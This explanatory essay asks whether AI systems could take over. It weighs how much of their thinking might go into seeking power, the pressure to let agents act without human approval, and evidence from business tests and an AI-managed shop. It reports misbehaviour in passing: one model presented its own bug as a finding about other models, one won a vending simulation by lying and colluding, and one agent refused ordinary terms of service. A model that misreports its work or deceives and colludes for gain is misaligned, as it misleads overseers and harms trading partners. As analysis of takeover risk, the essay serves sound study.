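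Winning customers is different from ruling people, and at first the gains would go to whoever owned the firm, as Grace says of AI labour in general. But ownership might give less control over time. Patel expects the AI managers to know everything about the business and the shareholders to know almost nothing, so the shareholders could still vote but wouldn't know how to use their votes.

### How much thinking, and on whose side

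Grace argues that whether AI systems could take over depends on how much thinking they do in total. They probably couldn't if all of them together were only slightly more capable than John von Neumann, but they probably could if they matched a million present-day civilisations. It also depends on how much of that thinking serves their own aims. If they did as much thinking as 500 million people, and one part in 10,000 of it went into gaining power for themselves, that would be equivalent to 50,000 people plotting full-time. That is a lot, but they would have far more opponents.

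Amodei imagines 50 million people in a data centre, all more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, and thinks this "country" would have a fairly good chance of taking over the world if it chose to. Comparing the AI to a country credits it with territory, a treasury and its own police, which it would not have in a data centre on another country's soil.

People opposing an AI would have AI as well. Grace gives the example of an AI agent that makes pictures, which would have been much faster than an artist in 2015 but hardly faster than an artist with an image generator in late 2022. She expects agents to keep an advantage in work that needs rapid reactions. But in a large, one-off task such as advanced science, the time a person spends picking up a tool hardly matters.

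*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026, interactive AI agents at the company worked six hours for every hour that employees worked. Individual employees produced more as they adopted these tools, but even non-technical staff would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents wrote. According to *The Agent Workforce Kit* (Dominguez, 2026), the study also found that agents spend 80% of an interactive session idle, waiting for a person to answer.

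An agent that never had to wait for a person to reply could in principle do five times as much in the same session. Companies and armies therefore have a strong incentive to let agents act without asking for approval. People with AI tools may be as capable as independent AI agents and still lose to them, because people are slow to reply.

### What current systems are good at

Today's systems are far better at some of the relevant skills than at others. In mathematics, they are as good as or better than the best humans. GPT-6 Astra achieved a near-perfect score on FrontierMath's hardest problems and, according to OpenAI, helped solve problems that had long been open. AI systems have also improved quickly at strategy games. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that within six months the best models went from struggling to beat the video game Slay the Spire to winning over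 90% of games at its basic difficulty.

Ordinary office work has been harder. In Epoch AI's November tests, none of the six models did any task to the standard Epoch expects of its employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that in an earlier round the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Some of the mistakes were basic. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set too low a limit on the length of answers, so 22% of runs returned nothing. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing, and a person plotting to take power would soon fail if they mistook their own errors for information about their opponents in this way.

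The result slightly understates what models can do, because Epoch AI had dropped a chart-making task once Claude Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably. A test that drops its easiest tasks will keep showing failure for a while, even as models improve.

Agents have done worse at running real businesses. Andon Labs, a start-up that tests AI in commercial settings, let three leading models start five businesses each, with $1,000 per business and no human help. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* that all 15 lost money. GPT-6.2 Astra had the smallest average loss, $89, but made no sales. Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* lists the other models' ventures, including a funeral-programme printer that made two sales and lost $503. Few human founders make a profit in their first 77 hours either, so these results are better evidence of how well the agents judge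 what people want to buy than of how their businesses would do over a year.

One AI has already had authority over people, on a very small scale. In April 2026, Andon Labs opened a shop in San Francisco with an AI managing human staff. In August the AI decided to dismiss an employee, as Barmann (2026) reports in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*. This was power in the narrow sense, but Andon Labs had granted all of it and could take it back. By September the shop had almost no customers and was losing money fast.

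### Skills nobody has trained, and things nobody allows

In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) judges Claude Fable 5.2 to be almost as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks a person can do with a computer. His definition explicitly excludes dealing with other people, which took up most of Stalin's and Genghis Khan's time. Anthropic's Peter McCrory similarly observes that the US Labor Department's list includes no occupation for which Claude handles all the tasks (Fortune, 2026).

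Training in code and proofs need not produce political skill. A model's abilities can differ even between two technical fields. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee found that the model with the record in mathematics trailed Claude Fable 5.1 at programming. But models also learn from an enormous amount of writing about politics, and chatbots are already fairly persuasive in short conversations. A company that wants to sell AI managers also has a commercial reason to train them to recruit, bargain and judge character. The present gap between technical and political skill may therefore reflect what customers have paid for so far.

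An AI's lack of power also reflects what people permit. Most AI systems act only when given a task, and they can't legally own what they earn. The rules of Andon Labs' test banned the agents from approaching strangers, which is how many human founders find their first customers. GPT-6.2 Astra also refused to accept websites' terms of service, which most founders accept without reading. An AI may lack power because nobody has let it try, so its lack of power, like Einstein's, doesn't prove a lack of ability.

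Simulations let an AI try strategies without harming anyone. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, models run an imaginary vending machine business for a year. GPT-6 Astra has the best result so far, finishing with about $15,500 on average. Claude Opus 5 held the previous record, and *AI Got Downright Ruthless When Told to Run a Vending Machine* (LampLighter, 2026) relays a TechCrunch report that it did so by lying and colluding. A simulated year is probably too short to show whether Claude Opus 5 would have run out of willing trading partners.
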